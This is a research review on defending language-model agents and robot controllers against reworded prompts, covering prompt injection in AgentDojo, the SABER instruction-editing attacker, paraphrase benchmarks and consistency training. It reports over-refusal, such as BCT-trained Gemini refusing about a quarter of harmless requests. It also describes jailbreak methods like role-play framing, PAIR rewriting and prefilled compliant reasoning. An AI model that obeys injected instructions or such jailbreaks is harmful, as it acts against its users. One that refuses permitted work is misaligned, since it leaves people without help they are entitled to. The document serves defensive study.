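# Defending language-model agents against rewritten prompts: representation alignment, input filtering and paraphrase detection

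## What a rewriting attack on an agent is

An AI agent is a language model, or a system built around one, that acts in steps. It calls a tool or moves a robot arm, reads the result, and uses it to choose the next step. Most of what steers it is text, such as the user's request, the documents it opens, and its notes from earlier work. A rewriting attack changes the wording of an instruction the agent will read, so that the agent fails, obeys the wrong person, or does something it should refuse. The attacker does not need to break into any software. Language models take in instructions and data as one stream of text and, as Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues point out in *AgentDojo* (2024), have no formal way to tell the two apart.

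### The agent loop

Suppose an assistant can read a woman's email and make payments from her account. She types, "Pay the electricity bill that came this week." The software puts this request after a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and passes both to the model. The model responds with a tool call to search the inbox. The software runs the search and appends the emails it finds to the text. The model reads the longer text, finds the bill, calls the payment tool with an amount and an account number, and gets a confirmation. This loop continues until the model replies without calling a tool.

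He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, write the model's input at step $t$ as

$$H_t = (s,\; t_u,\; a_{1:t-1},\; o_{1:t-1})$$

where $s$ is the system prompt, $t_u$ the user's task, $a$ the agent's earlier actions and $o$ the results, or observations, that those actions returned. The system prompt and the user's task count as trusted. The observations do not, because anybody who can send the woman an email can write part of them.

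Many agents also have a memory, which carries text from one session into the next. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots and similar systems, treats the user's instruction as one entry point and groups memory, retrieved documents and tool results as another. Memory is the more dangerous part of the second group. A hostile email usually affects the agent once, whereas a hostile note in memory can come back at every retrieval, and automatic summarising may entrench it further. Only two of the 58 attack studies in the survey, which runs to August 2026, directly cover the entry point that includes memory.

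### Three kinds of rewriting

Suppose an attacker changes the woman's own request on its way to the model, perhaps by tampering with the app she types into. This is an *altered user instruction*. The attacker can write to the user's channel and aims to make the agent fail or act unsafely on a legitimate task. *SABER* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies this attack on robots controlled by vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The attacker may edit only the instruction, by at most 200 characters, and learns from the robot's behaviour without seeing the model's weights. The edits include typing errors, changed words and added clauses.

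The agent should ignore the change of wording and act as it would have on the original prompt. This is possible only if the original meaning can still be recovered from the rewritten text. Some of the edits in the *SABER* toolbox swap an attribute of an object. Once "the red mug" has become "the blue mug", the text no longer contains what the user wanted, so even an agent that tolerates changes of wording cannot recover it.

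In a *reworded injection*, the woman's request arrives intact, but a stranger has sent an email containing an instruction to pay him, worded to pass as ordinary correspondence. In the threat model of He and colleagues, such an attacker can put any content into the agent's observations but cannot change the system prompt, the user's task or the model's weights. The agent should pay the electricity bill and ignore the stranger's instruction. Refusing to do anything would be a failure, since the user asked for nothing wrong.

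An agent that ignored everything from outside would also fail, because some tasks depend on outside content. One AgentDojo task, for example, is to invite a colleague to a Slack workspace using the email address on her website. A test that looks only at wording can't determine which sentences are hostile, because that depends on who wrote them and whether they serve the task at hand. In AgentDojo's travel tasks, a user's request for the cheapest top-rated hotel in London is worded almost the same as an attacker's request to reserve the most expensive hotel in Paris.

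In a *reworded harmful request*, the user is the attacker and controls the trusted channel. He asks the assistant to help with, say, a fraud, and words the request so that the model does not recognise it as something it would normally refuse. The model should refuse, as it would the plain version. *StepGuard* (2026) describes AgentHarm as a set of openly malicious multi-step tasks, in areas such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment, that tests whether agents do so. A robot that fails to refuse does not necessarily cause harm. Liu and colleagues explain in their survey that its plan must also fit the malicious goal and the machine must be able to carry it out, and they warn that counting every non-refusal as a successful attack overstates the danger.

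An agent should ignore the change of wording in an altered user instruction, ignore an injected instruction altogether, and refuse a harmful request. A defence can work well for one of these cases and be useless for another. For example, training a model to treat a reworded prompt like its original makes sense for user instructions and harmful requests, which have an original. It is less clear what this training would mean for a hostile sentence in an email, because the clean counterpart is the email without that sentence.

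### AgentDojo and LIBERO

Much of the evidence on injections comes from AgentDojo, a simulated office in which agents call tools that read and change stored data, such as an inbox, a calendar or a bank account. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals and paired each task with every attacker goal in the same environment, for a total of 629 attack cases.

| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Attack cases |
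|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |

In AgentDojo, the hostile text sits where an outsider could plausibly have put it, for example inside an email that the task requires the agent to open. Fixed functions check the resulting state, such as whether the money moved or the appointment exists. An earlier benchmark used a language model as judge, but an injection good enough to fool the agent might also fool the judge. AgentDojo has grown since its first version, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 test cases. Studies run different subsets, so two AgentDojo percentages may not cover the same cases. Each case is a single session, so the benchmark leaves out attacks that are stored in the agent's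 memory and take effect later.

LIBERO serves the same purpose for altered instructions to robots, although Liu, Zhu and colleagues built it to study how robots keep learning new tasks, not for security work (*LIBERO*, 2023). It contains 130 simulated manipulation tasks, each with a written instruction and 50 human demonstrations. A task counts as done when certain logical conditions hold in the simulator, such as the bowl being on the plate. Attack studies mostly use four groups of ten tasks. Spatial varies where objects are placed, Object varies what the robot must pick up, Goal varies what it must do, and Long requires several actions in sequence.

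The instructions are short. *Dynamic Mixture of Progressive Parameter-Efficient Expert Library for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2025) lists "put the bowl on the stove" and "turn on the stove" among those in the Goal group. All ten Goal tasks share the same objects in the same layout, so the robot cannot tell from the camera image which task to do and must rely on the instruction. Changing the instruction ought to do the most damage there. Oddly, in the original LIBERO experiments, robots that received a full description of the task did no better than robots that received only a task identifier. Those models were small by today's standards, but the result suggests that a robot can learn to use its instruction as a label without understanding much of it.

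### Attack success, utility and false alarms

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Definitions of an attempt and a goal differ between studies. In AgentDojo, ASR is the share of attack cases in which the agent carries out the hostile task. Wu and colleagues define it as the drop in the robot's task success, so a fall from 93.9% to 73.3% gives an ASR of 20.6%.

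Attacks also succeed more often when the attacker can try repeatedly. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that single attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra succeeded 18.3% of the time on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark in the style of AgentDojo, while at least one of ten attempts succeeded in 45.0% of cases. If every case had been equally vulnerable, at least one of ten independent attempts would have succeeded in about 87% of them, so the weakness is evidently concentrated in some cases.

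Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes. Researchers measure it both on clean inputs and under attack, and ASR means little without it. Suppose 100 of the woman's bills arrive along with hostile emails, and the unprotected assistant pays 60 bills and obeys 40 of the attackers. If her bank then installs a filter that halts the assistant whenever an email mentions money, ASR falls to zero, but so does utility, because every bill mentions money.

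Published results include milder versions of this. Debenedetti and colleagues added a detector to GPT-4o that stopped the agent at any suspected injection. ASR fell to about 8%, but utility under attack also fell, from 50.0% to 21.1%. A weak model can also look safe, because it often fails at the attacker's task as well as the user's. With no added defence, Command R+ had an ASR of 0.95%, compared with 47.7% for GPT-4o, but it completed only 25.4% of the clean tasks, compared with 69.0%.

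Clean utility alone can mislead in the other direction. In tests by He and colleagues on the small open model Qwen3-4B, the PIGuard filter reduced the ASR of fixed attacks from 33.3% to 3.33%. Clean utility did not fall (61.9% without the filter, 63.9% with it), but utility under attack dropped from 44.5% to 33.8%. The two studies also define "utility under attack" slightly differently. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill and it pays both the bill and the attacker, He and colleagues still count the user's task as completed, but Debenedetti and colleagues do not.

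A false alarm is a harmless input that a defence flags as an attack. Even a low false-alarm rate adds up in an agent, because it reads many texts per task. The longest AgentDojo tasks need 18 tool calls. If a filter flags 1% of harmless tool results, independently of one another, and the agent stops at the first alarm, about one in six of these tasks will fail even without an attack.

A static attack is fixed in advance, while an adaptive attacker tries a wording against the defence in place, watches what the agent does and revises the wording. The attacker can use a search that refines the text case by case, or train a second language model on that model's own successes and failures. Debenedetti et al. warned that a fixed set of attacks would not be enough, because it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops any specific attack. He et al. found that the highest attack success rate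 against each defence rose by an average of 15.8 percentage points when they moved from static to adaptive attacks, though they ran the adaptive attacks on 40 cases chosen for their vulnerability and the static ones on 420.

### Representations and adapters

Some of the defences work on the model's internal representations. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector (a list of numbers, often thousands) for each token at each layer. This vector is called a representation, "hidden state" or "activation". A separate embedding model can turn a whole sentence into one vector.

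The usual way to compare two of these vectors is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries. The denominator is the product of their lengths, and dividing by it makes the result depend only on direction. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96.

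If a model gives a sentence and its paraphrase very different vectors, training can bring the vectors closer together. But similar vectors don't guarantee the same intent. He and colleagues note that two injections can lie close together in an embedding space and still redirect the agent in different ways, or lie far apart and use the same strategy. The London and Paris hotel requests would probably lie close together too, even though they name different cities.

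To change a model's representations, researchers usually fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on new examples. Doing this to every weight of a large model is expensive. The method in *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. In the notation of *BaLoRA* (2026), a layer with weight matrix $\theta_0$ computes

$$y = \theta_0 x + \theta_B\theta_A x$$

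where $\theta_0$ has $k \times d$ entries, $\theta_A$ has $r \times d$ and $\theta_B$ has $k \times r$, with $r$ much smaller than $k$ and $d$. For $k = d = 4096$ and $r = 16$ the full matrix has 16.8 million entries and the two small ones have 131,072 between them, less than 1%. $\theta_B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. Afterwards the developer can add the product $\theta_B\theta_A$ into $\theta_0$, and the adapted model runs as fast as before. The saving is open to both sides: Wu and colleagues trained their attacking model with LoRA.

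### Where the defences act

Three competing families of defence act at different points in the agent's loop. Representation alignment acts inside the model, as it turns the accumulated text into the next action. It uses training, or in some versions a correction applied while the model runs, to control where the representations of attacked inputs lie relative to those of clean ones. Input filtering acts earlier, between the tool and the model. A classifier blocks a suspicious email before it joins the context, or a cleaning step removes or rewrites the instructions in the email and lets the rest through. Paraphrase detection also works on incoming text. It checks whether an input has the same meaning as a known attack or a known legitimate instruction, and it can check the user's own request before the agent acts.

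## How much a change of wording alters what agents do

An agent can fail on a reworded instruction because an attacker chose the wording to make it fail, or because an ordinary user happened to write "novel" where the training data had "book". Both kinds of failure count the same in a success rate, and studies of deliberate attacks don't always separate them.

### A trained attacker against six robots

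The attacker in SABER is itself a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with tools for editing a robot's instruction. Wu and colleagues first had it imitate editing sessions by GPT-5 mini, a larger OpenAI model, and then trained it by trial and error. In each trial the robot carries out the task twice, with the original instruction and with the edited one. The attacker's reward is

$$R = R_O - \lambda P_{\text{stealth}}$$

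where $R_O$ measures how well the attack met its objective, $P_{\text{stealth}}$ grows with the number of tool calls and changed characters, and $\lambda$ sets how much those count. For an attacker meant to cause failure, $R_O$ is 1 if the robot succeeded before the edit and fails after it, and 0 otherwise. Wu and colleagues trained two more attackers. One makes the robot take more steps than it needs, and the other makes it break physical constraints, for example by colliding with things or using too much force.

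All three attackers were trained against one vision-language-action model (VLA), π0.5, on seven tasks from each of the four LIBERO groups. They were tested on the remaining three tasks in each group, against π0.5 and five other VLAs.

| LIBERO group | Success, original instruction | Success, edited instruction | Points lost | Action length | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 95.6% | 86.7% | 8.9 | ×1.95 | ×1.06 |
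| Object | 97.8% | 88.9% | 8.9 | ×1.44 | ×0.99 |
| Goal | 100.0% | 51.1% | 48.9 | ×2.56 | ×2.59 |
| Long | 82.2% | 66.7% | 15.5 | ×1.15 | ×1.39 |
| All | 93.9% | 73.3% | 20.6 | ×1.55 | ×1.33 |

The last two columns come from the separate attackers trained for those objectives, so no single edit produced the whole row.

The samples are small. Each robot attempted each task five times, for 15 episodes per group, so one episode changes a robot's score for a group by 6.7 points. The 8.9-point drop on Spatial amounts to one or two episodes per robot. The drop on Goal is much harder to explain by chance, since even the least affected robot fell from 100% to 66.7% and the most affected fell to 33.3%. Across all six robots, the edits led to 74 fewer successes in 360 episodes, and 44 of those lost successes were on Goal, though Goal included only three tasks.

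Training the attacker added little to the attack's strength. GPT-5 mini, with the same editing tools but no training for the attack, lowered the robot's success rate by 14.5 percentage points, compared with 16.7 for the trained attacker. The trained attacker's figures match those for π0.5 alone, so the comparison probably covers 60 episodes, which would make the gap little more than one episode. The trained attacker did make smaller edits, changing an average of 76 characters instead of 169, apparently across the three objectives.

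### Whether the edits kept the meaning

Wu and colleagues describe the edits as small and plausible, but they measure only tool calls and changed characters. They report no check, by people or by a model, that an edited instruction keeps its meaning. Character counts are a poor substitute for that check, because changing "turn on the stove" to "turn off the stove" takes only two character edits but reverses the request. Rewording the original as "could you get the burner going?" changes nearly every character but preserves the meaning.

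The reward also gives the attacker no reason to preserve the instruction's meaning. The simulator checks whether the robot completed the original task, so if an edit names a different object and the robot follows the edited instruction exactly, the episode counts as a failure and the attacker is rewarded. Such edits would work best on Goal, where changing a word can turn one feasible task into another, so we can't tell from the large loss there whether the edits confused the robots or redirected them.

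The paper's description of the edits doesn't rule out either explanation. The attacker trained to cause failure changed only 13 characters per episode on average, and it came to rely mostly on edits to whole words, with typing errors contributing little. Thirteen characters are enough to replace a word or two, and the replacement could be a synonym or the name or colour of another object.

The 55% increase in action length has a similar problem. The attacker that produced it changed 122 characters per episode, while an instruction like "put the bowl on the stove" has only 25. Edits that large probably consist mostly of added clauses. The attacker's toolbox includes clauses that ask the robot to verify something or to break the task into steps, and a robot that obeyed them would take longer.

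So the 20.6 points are best read as an upper limit on what this attacker achieved by wording alone. They remain a fair measure of the harm an attacker can do with access to the instruction, because the user doesn't get what she asked for in either case. But only part of that loss, of unknown size, is open to a defence that works on phrasing. (The problem is smaller for an injection camouflaged as ordinary text, since that attacker wants a specific act and needs the meaning of his instruction to survive.)

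### Robots and ordinary paraphrases

Robots' performance on reworded instructions that nobody selected for harm gives one baseline for judging SABER's effect. LIBERO-Para is a set of 4,092 such instructions. According to *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), 870 of them reword the action, 259 reword the reference to an object and 2,963 do both. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) tested several open robot models on the set without adapting them to it, and their success rates ranged from 51.16% to 82.24%.

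The lowest success rate in that range is about the same as the robots' success rate on Goal under SABER's attack. The two experiments used different sets of models and tasks, so this doesn't prove that the attack is no worse than ordinary speech, but it does mean that a robot can fail on nearly half its instructions without any attacker. The spread of 31 points also shows that some VLAs are more vulnerable to rewording than others. This vulnerability has little to do with how well a model copes with visual disturbance. OpenPI had the best average on a broader robustness test, at 85.31%, but came fourth on the paraphrases.

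The kind of rewording also matters. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), the robot model GR00T-N1.7 completed 61.5%, 62.0% and 61.0% of tasks at three increasing levels of paraphrase, so heavier paraphrasing did no further damage. With typing errors, its completion rate fell from 61.0% at the lightest level to 42.5% at the heaviest. Typing errors were of little use to SABER's attacker, but it was working under limits on tool calls and edits. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* sensibly concludes that any single figure for "language robustness" depends heavily on how the testers constructed the rewordings.

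### Tool-calling models with the names left intact

Models that call software tools seem much steadier. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 199 requests from five existing benchmarks. Each request required a correct tool call in a single turn. The models ranged from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, apart from OpenAI's o4-mini, whose size is not public. A language model reworded the requests, reworded the descriptions of the tools and their parameters, or added typing errors. The table shows the average effect across the 21 models and the results of an audit in which another model, GPT-5.4, scored about 50 pairs of original and altered text for each type of change, from 1 (intent broken) to 5 (identical).

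| Change | Average effect on accuracy (points) | Range across models | Mean audit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors in the request | −7.7 | −13.1 to −3.0 | 4.94 |
| Reworded request | −2.1 | −8.5 to +1.0 | 5.00 |
| Reworded tool descriptions | −0.3 | −4.5 to +1.5 | 4.98 |
| Reworded parameter descriptions | −0.7 | −5.0 to +1.5 | 4.72 |

With 199 requests, the 95% margin of error on one model's change is around nine points, so even the largest loss from reworded requests, 8.5 points for o4-mini, could be noise. The direction of the change across models is more informative, and it suggests that rewording requests causes a small real loss while rewording descriptions causes almost none.

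The audit is a useful safeguard that SABER lacks, although it uses a model rather than human readers. No pair scored 2 or lower, but the lower-scoring pairs show how easily a paraphrase can change the meaning. One rewrite turned "standard deviation" into "variance measure", which is a different quantity. One set of typing errors altered the names of a patient and a doctor. A model that copied those names faithfully would have passed the wrong values to the tool, so some of the damage from typing errors comes from changed content.

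The rewordings were also minor. Zhou and colleagues told the paraphrasing model to keep technical terms and not to change place names, personal names, numbers, dates or "specific entities". Over a third of the requests come from a benchmark of recorded dialogues, and in several audited examples from it, the rewording changed only a phrase, such as "account number" to "account ID". Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor had earlier found losses of 13–19% when they rephrased requests and modified the set of tools, with many errors in the values passed to the tools.

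False or misleading content did far more harm than new phrasing. In another part of the benchmark, Zhou and colleagues altered the names and descriptions that help a model choose between similar tools, and accuracy fell by about 40 points on average. The most common mistake was picking a tool whose name suggested efficiency even though its description listed a higher cost.

### Household agents and synonyms for objects

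Some text agents perform much worse when a paraphrase does change the names of things. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses ALFWorld, a household simulated entirely in text. The agent reads a description of what it can see, chooses an action, and has to open drawers and cabinets to find what it needs. ALFWorld builds its instructions from 12 templates, such as "put a book in sidetable", and agents are normally trained and tested on the same templates.

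Kim and colleagues reworded 226 instructions in 29 ways each, producing 6,554 rewordings. Nine of the ways reword only the action, ranging from a different verb to a bare hint ("the sidetable is currently missing a book"). Two reword only the objects, either by adding words to the name ("hardcover book") or by replacing it ("novel"). The other 18 combine an action change with an object change.

Three annotators compared 328 of the paraphrases with their originals and, by majority vote, judged 98.8% of them equivalent. The annotators belonged to the research group, but they finished before anyone had run the agents. They also saw which object each name was supposed to refer to, so they were judging equivalence within that particular house, where "novel" can only mean the book. Most of the doubtful cases were rare synonyms, such as "cackleberry" for an egg, and Kim and colleagues kept them.

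The tests covered five general models that received only a prompt, and agents trained on ALFWorld with four reinforcement-learning algorithms (PPO, GRPO, GiGPO and StraTA), each at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Every model lost between 21% and 52% of its original success rate. The table shows the two prompted models with the highest original scores and the trained 7-billion-parameter agents.

| Agent | Original instructions | Object names kept | Words added to names | Names replaced | All paraphrases |
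|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-3 (24B), prompted | 80.7% | 76.5% | 72.0% | 44.2% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompted | 82.1% | 77.5% | 72.9% | 31.7% | 60.1% |
| PPO-7B | 86.0% | 73.5% | 67.5% | 10.6% | 49.8% |
| GRPO-7B | 75.8% | 68.4% | 66.2% | 19.7% | 50.9% |
| GiGPO-7B | 95.8% | 89.2% | 86.8% | 12.1% | 61.8% |
| StraTA-7B | 92.1% | 89.6% | 85.5% | 15.0% | 62.5% |

Training raised scores on the original template instructions but barely raised them when the instructions were reworded with synonyms. GiGPO-7B beat the larger Qwen3-14B by 13.7 points on the original instructions but by only 1.7 points on the paraphrases.

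Agents often fail to pick up an object in view when the instruction uses a synonym, such as "novel" for "book", even though they can usually match the synonym to the original name. To test whether narrow training had made the agents worse at interpreting synonyms, Kim and colleagues gave each model a complete list of 82 object labels and asked which one a substituted name referred to. The 7-billion-parameter models chose correctly nearly 80% of the time, and training made no noticeable difference. When the target was in view, the trained agents took it at over 90% of steps if the instruction used the original name, but at only 20–56% if it used a synonym.

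Kim and colleagues attribute this to the agent's limited view of the house. An agent looking for a "novel" that has seen a "book" can't rule out that an unopened drawer contains an object labelled "novel". This fits the steady results in AgentRobustBench, where the models could see every tool and the names from the original request were kept. The pattern was the same but milder in a second benchmark, ScienceWorld, where agents carry out simple experiments. Rewording the action left scores between 50.4 and 52.2, compared with 50.9 for the original instructions, while synonyms lowered them to 29.9.

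### Substituting the familiar word

The proposed remedy, BINDIntent, needs no training. It sits between the user and the agent and replaces an unfamiliar name with the label of an object the agent has already seen, if the substitution looks safe.

It compares the name in the instruction, $s$, with each label seen so far, $v$, using word vectors and the distance $\delta(s,v) = 1 - \cos(E(s),E(v))$. At the start only an exact match counts, and the permitted distance grows with every step. Let $d^*_t$ be the distance to the closest label at step $t$. To estimate whether something closer might still turn up, BINDIntent fits a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for quantities that cannot fall below zero, to the permitted distances $D_t$. The chance that an unseen object is further away than the current best match is then

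$$p_t = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\exp\!\left(-(d^*_t/\eta)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

where $\eta$ and $\beta$ set the scale and shape of the curve, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over the values of both that are plausible given $D_t$. If $k_t$ places remain unopened, and each counts as one chance of finding a better match, the current match survives them all with probability

$$P_t = p_t^{\,k_t}$$

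With $p_t = 0.95$, $P_t$ is about 0.60 when ten places are unopened and about 0.90 when two are. BINDIntent makes the substitution at random, so that the probability of having made it by step $t$ equals the highest $P$ reached up to that step. After the substitution, the agent reads "book" instead of "novel".

This method raised GiGPO-7B's success rate from 12.1% to 57.6% on synonyms and from 61.8% to 77.4% on all paraphrases. Across the eight trained agents, it raised success on synonyms by 17.5 to 49.1 percentage points and added about 0.4 milliseconds per step. Waiting before substituting a label matters, because a version that always substituted the nearest label immediately lowered GiGPO-7B's success rate from 89.2% to 62.5% on instructions whose object names had never changed.

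Even with BINDIntent, GiGPO-7B scores well below the 95.8% it reached on the original templates. Prompted models of 14 billion parameters or more lost 2.8 to 4.2 points on instructions with unchanged names, and Kim and colleagues have not shown that BINDIntent helps with questions and hints. The method also assumes that the instruction is honest, so if an attacker replaced "book" with "mug", it would find the mug.

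### Which agents need an attacker to fail

Harmless rewording often makes the small trained household agents fail. An attacker would hardly need to search for a damaging phrase to use against GiGPO-7B, because an ordinary synonym makes it fail seven times out of eight. Robots controlled by vision-language-action models are also fragile to harmless rewording, some of them severely. SABER shows that someone who controls the instruction can do serious damage. But it doesn't check whether the rewritten instructions keep their original meaning, so it can't show how much more harmful deliberately chosen wording is than ordinary rewording.

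Single-turn tool callers seem the most likely to withstand ordinary rewording and fail only when an adversary chooses the words. That is still a guess, since Zhou and colleagues tested one paraphrase of each text and did not search for the worst one. Larger models may be less sensitive to rewording. Among the prompted models in ALFWorld, the relative loss was 46% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 21% for one with 24 billion, though Kim and colleagues caution that the smaller models were unreliable to begin with. None of these studies tested the largest current models.

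Separating the two kinds of fragility would require an experiment that compares an attacker like SABER's, restricted to edits that independent readers accept as equivalent, with random paraphrases of the same length. Until someone runs it, the clearest case for training a model to treat a reworded instruction like the original, as some researchers have tried with vision-language-action models (VLAs), is reliability for honest users.

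## Training the model to treat a reworded instruction like the original

A model that handles a plain request correctly but fails on a reworded version already has the right behaviour, so the developer only needs to extend that behaviour to the new wording. Consistency training does this by using what the model already does with the original prompt as the training target for the reworded one.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, contrast this with training on a fixed set of prompts and approved responses, which goes out of date. If the developer changes the rules on what the model may say, training on the old responses still teaches the model the old rules. Responses from an older model can also make a newer one worse. Using a target that the model has just produced avoids both problems.

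Ideally, a model would compute the same thing for any two prompts that mean the same thing. Developers would then need no list of attacks, because rewording a prompt would have no effect. In practice, they still have to choose the plain prompts for training and decide how to reword them. They also have to remove prompts that the model handles badly even in plain form, since training on those would make it consistently unsafe. They hope that tolerance learned from some rewordings will extend to others that nobody thought of.

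### Matching representations

Irpan and colleagues first checked whether matching representations would help. They tested this on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, a multiple-choice question and recorded its representations. Then they gave it the same question with a hint in favour of a wrong answer, and overwrote the new representations with the recorded ones. The model resisted the hint 86% of the time, compared with 49% without overwriting and 65% when they overwrote only one layer.

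Overwriting requires the plain prompt, which a deployed system doesn't have if an attacker has changed the wording. Activation consistency training (ACT) instead adjusts the model's weights so that the modified prompt produces the same representations as the plain one.

The training uses pairs of prompts, such as a plain request for help with a fraud and a version that presents the request as research for a crime novel. A frozen copy of the original model reads the plain request once, and the researchers store its representations at every layer. The copy being trained then reads the novelist's version, and the loss measures how far its representations lie from the stored ones. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, write it as

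$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t \in T} \left\lVert h_\theta(p_{\text{mod}})[\ell,t] - h_{\theta_0}(p_{\text{plain}})[\ell,t] \right\rVert^2$$

where $h[\ell,t]$ is the representation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, $\theta_0$ stands for the frozen weights, $\theta$ for the weights in training, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over pairs. The second term never changes, so training can only move the modified prompt towards the plain one.

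$T$ is the set of token positions that the two prompts share at their ends. The requests may have no words in common, but chat software adds the same marker tokens after each one to close the user's turn and open the model's. By the time the model reaches these tokens, it has processed the whole request and is about to respond. In the experiments by Shah and colleagues, the shared ending is typically about six tokens long. Irpan and colleagues had also tried matching every position, but the model's behaviour diverged.

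An older method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), looks only at the output. The original model responds to the plain request, and its response $y$ becomes the text that the trained model should produce when it reads the modified version:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid p_{\text{mod}}, y_{<i})$$

This loss is small whenever the model gives each token of $y$ a high probability, regardless of how it computes those probabilities.

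The two methods change a model in different ways. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B with BCT to resist sycophancy, the model's representations of paired prompts moved further apart. Training with ACT barely reduced the BCT loss. A model can therefore learn to respond the same way to two prompts while representing them less alike than before.

### Output training looked stronger in 2025

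The two methods did about equally well on sycophancy. Gemma 3 27B resisted wrong suggestions 67.8% of the time before training, 80.1% after ACT and 79.5% after BCT. The methods differed on reworded harmful requests, or "jailbreaks". To build the training pairs, Irpan and colleagues added role-play scenarios, prefixes and suffixes to harmful requests, or hid a request in a long list of harmless ones. They kept the 830 to 1,330 cases per model in which the model refused the plain version but answered the modified one.

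The table shows results for the three largest models. ClearHarm and WildguardTest are sets of harmful requests. The last column uses harmless prompts from WildJailbreak that resemble jailbreaks in style.

| Model | Training | ASR, ClearHarm | ASR, WildguardTest | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | None | 71.3% | 44.4% | 93.3% |
| | ACT | 13.5% | 24.6% | 95.2% |
| | BCT | 3.5% | 17.4% | 90.5% |
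| Gemma 3 27B | None | 76.4% | 55.5% | 97.1% |
| | ACT | 56.3% | 38.7% | 100.0% |
| | BCT | 11.0% | 18.4% | 89.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 98.1% |
| | ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 95.2% |
| | BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 73.1% |

BCT stopped more attacks than ACT on every model, but after BCT Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about a quarter of the harmless requests. Far more attacks succeeded after ACT, though it hardly affected how the models responded to harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues suggest that ACT taught the models to be cautious about classifying prompts as unsafe, so they miss many unsafe prompts but rarely mistake a harmless prompt for an unsafe one.

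The evidence that ACT causes fewer refusals of harmless requests than BCT comes from small samples. The WildJailbreak set contains 105 prompts. On a second set of 86 harmless questions, Gemini answered 89.5% before training, 81.4% after ACT and 77.9% after BCT, and the difference between the two methods is well within the margin of error. BCT's added refusals may also be avoidable, because developers normally include harmless requests that look harmful in the training data, and Irpan and colleagues left these out to compare the methods in isolation.

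Training with both losses did not improve on BCT alone, possibly because the BCT loss dominated the training. Averaged over the two attack sets, Gemini's ASR was 5.7% with BCT alone and 6.6% with both.

### Activation training looked stronger in 2026

Shah and colleagues repeated the comparison on five open reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they respond. Their jailbreaks are closer to pure rewording. Most come from PAIR, a method in which one language model keeps rewriting a harmful request until another complies. Each model trained on about 100 pairs of plain and rewritten requests, and on 100 ordinary prompts paired with themselves. The full loss is

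$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}}$$

where the second part applies the same loss to the ordinary prompts and so penalises any change in how the model treats them.

For the adaptive test, Shah and colleagues trained a new attacker against each model and each defence. The attacker, based on Qwen2.5-7B, learned from its successes and got 40 attempts at each harmful request. A request counted as broken if any attempt succeeded.

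| Model | Fixed attacks: no defence | ACT | BCT | Adaptive attacks: no defence | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 94% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 0.0% | 18.4% | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2% | 2.4% | 51.0% | 100% | 14% | 36% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5% | 11.2% | 14.3% | 88% | 33% | 57% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 97% | 0% | 15% |

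Under adaptive attack, ACT did better than BCT on four models and equally well on the fifth, reversing the earlier ranking. The ranking on side effects also changed, though the two papers measured different ones. Shah and colleagues measured scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which fell by 2.7 to 7.9 points with ACT and by 0.4 to 2.4 with BCT. They did not repeat the test with harmless requests that look harmful, so the 2025 finding that ACT causes fewer needless refusals has not been tested on these models.

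Shah and colleagues attribute the reversal to the chain of thought. BCT has to teach the model hundreds or thousands of tokens of safe reasoning, and the model may learn to refuse only when its reasoning has been safe. ACT acts on the last tokens before the reasoning starts. To test this explanation, they took reasoning that had led an undefended model to comply, gave it to the defended models as if it were their own, and let them write the response. All five ACT models still refused at least 98% of the time, while most BCT models complied in most cases. When they also supplied the first sentence of a compliant response on Qwen3-8B, the ACT model still refused all 82 requests.

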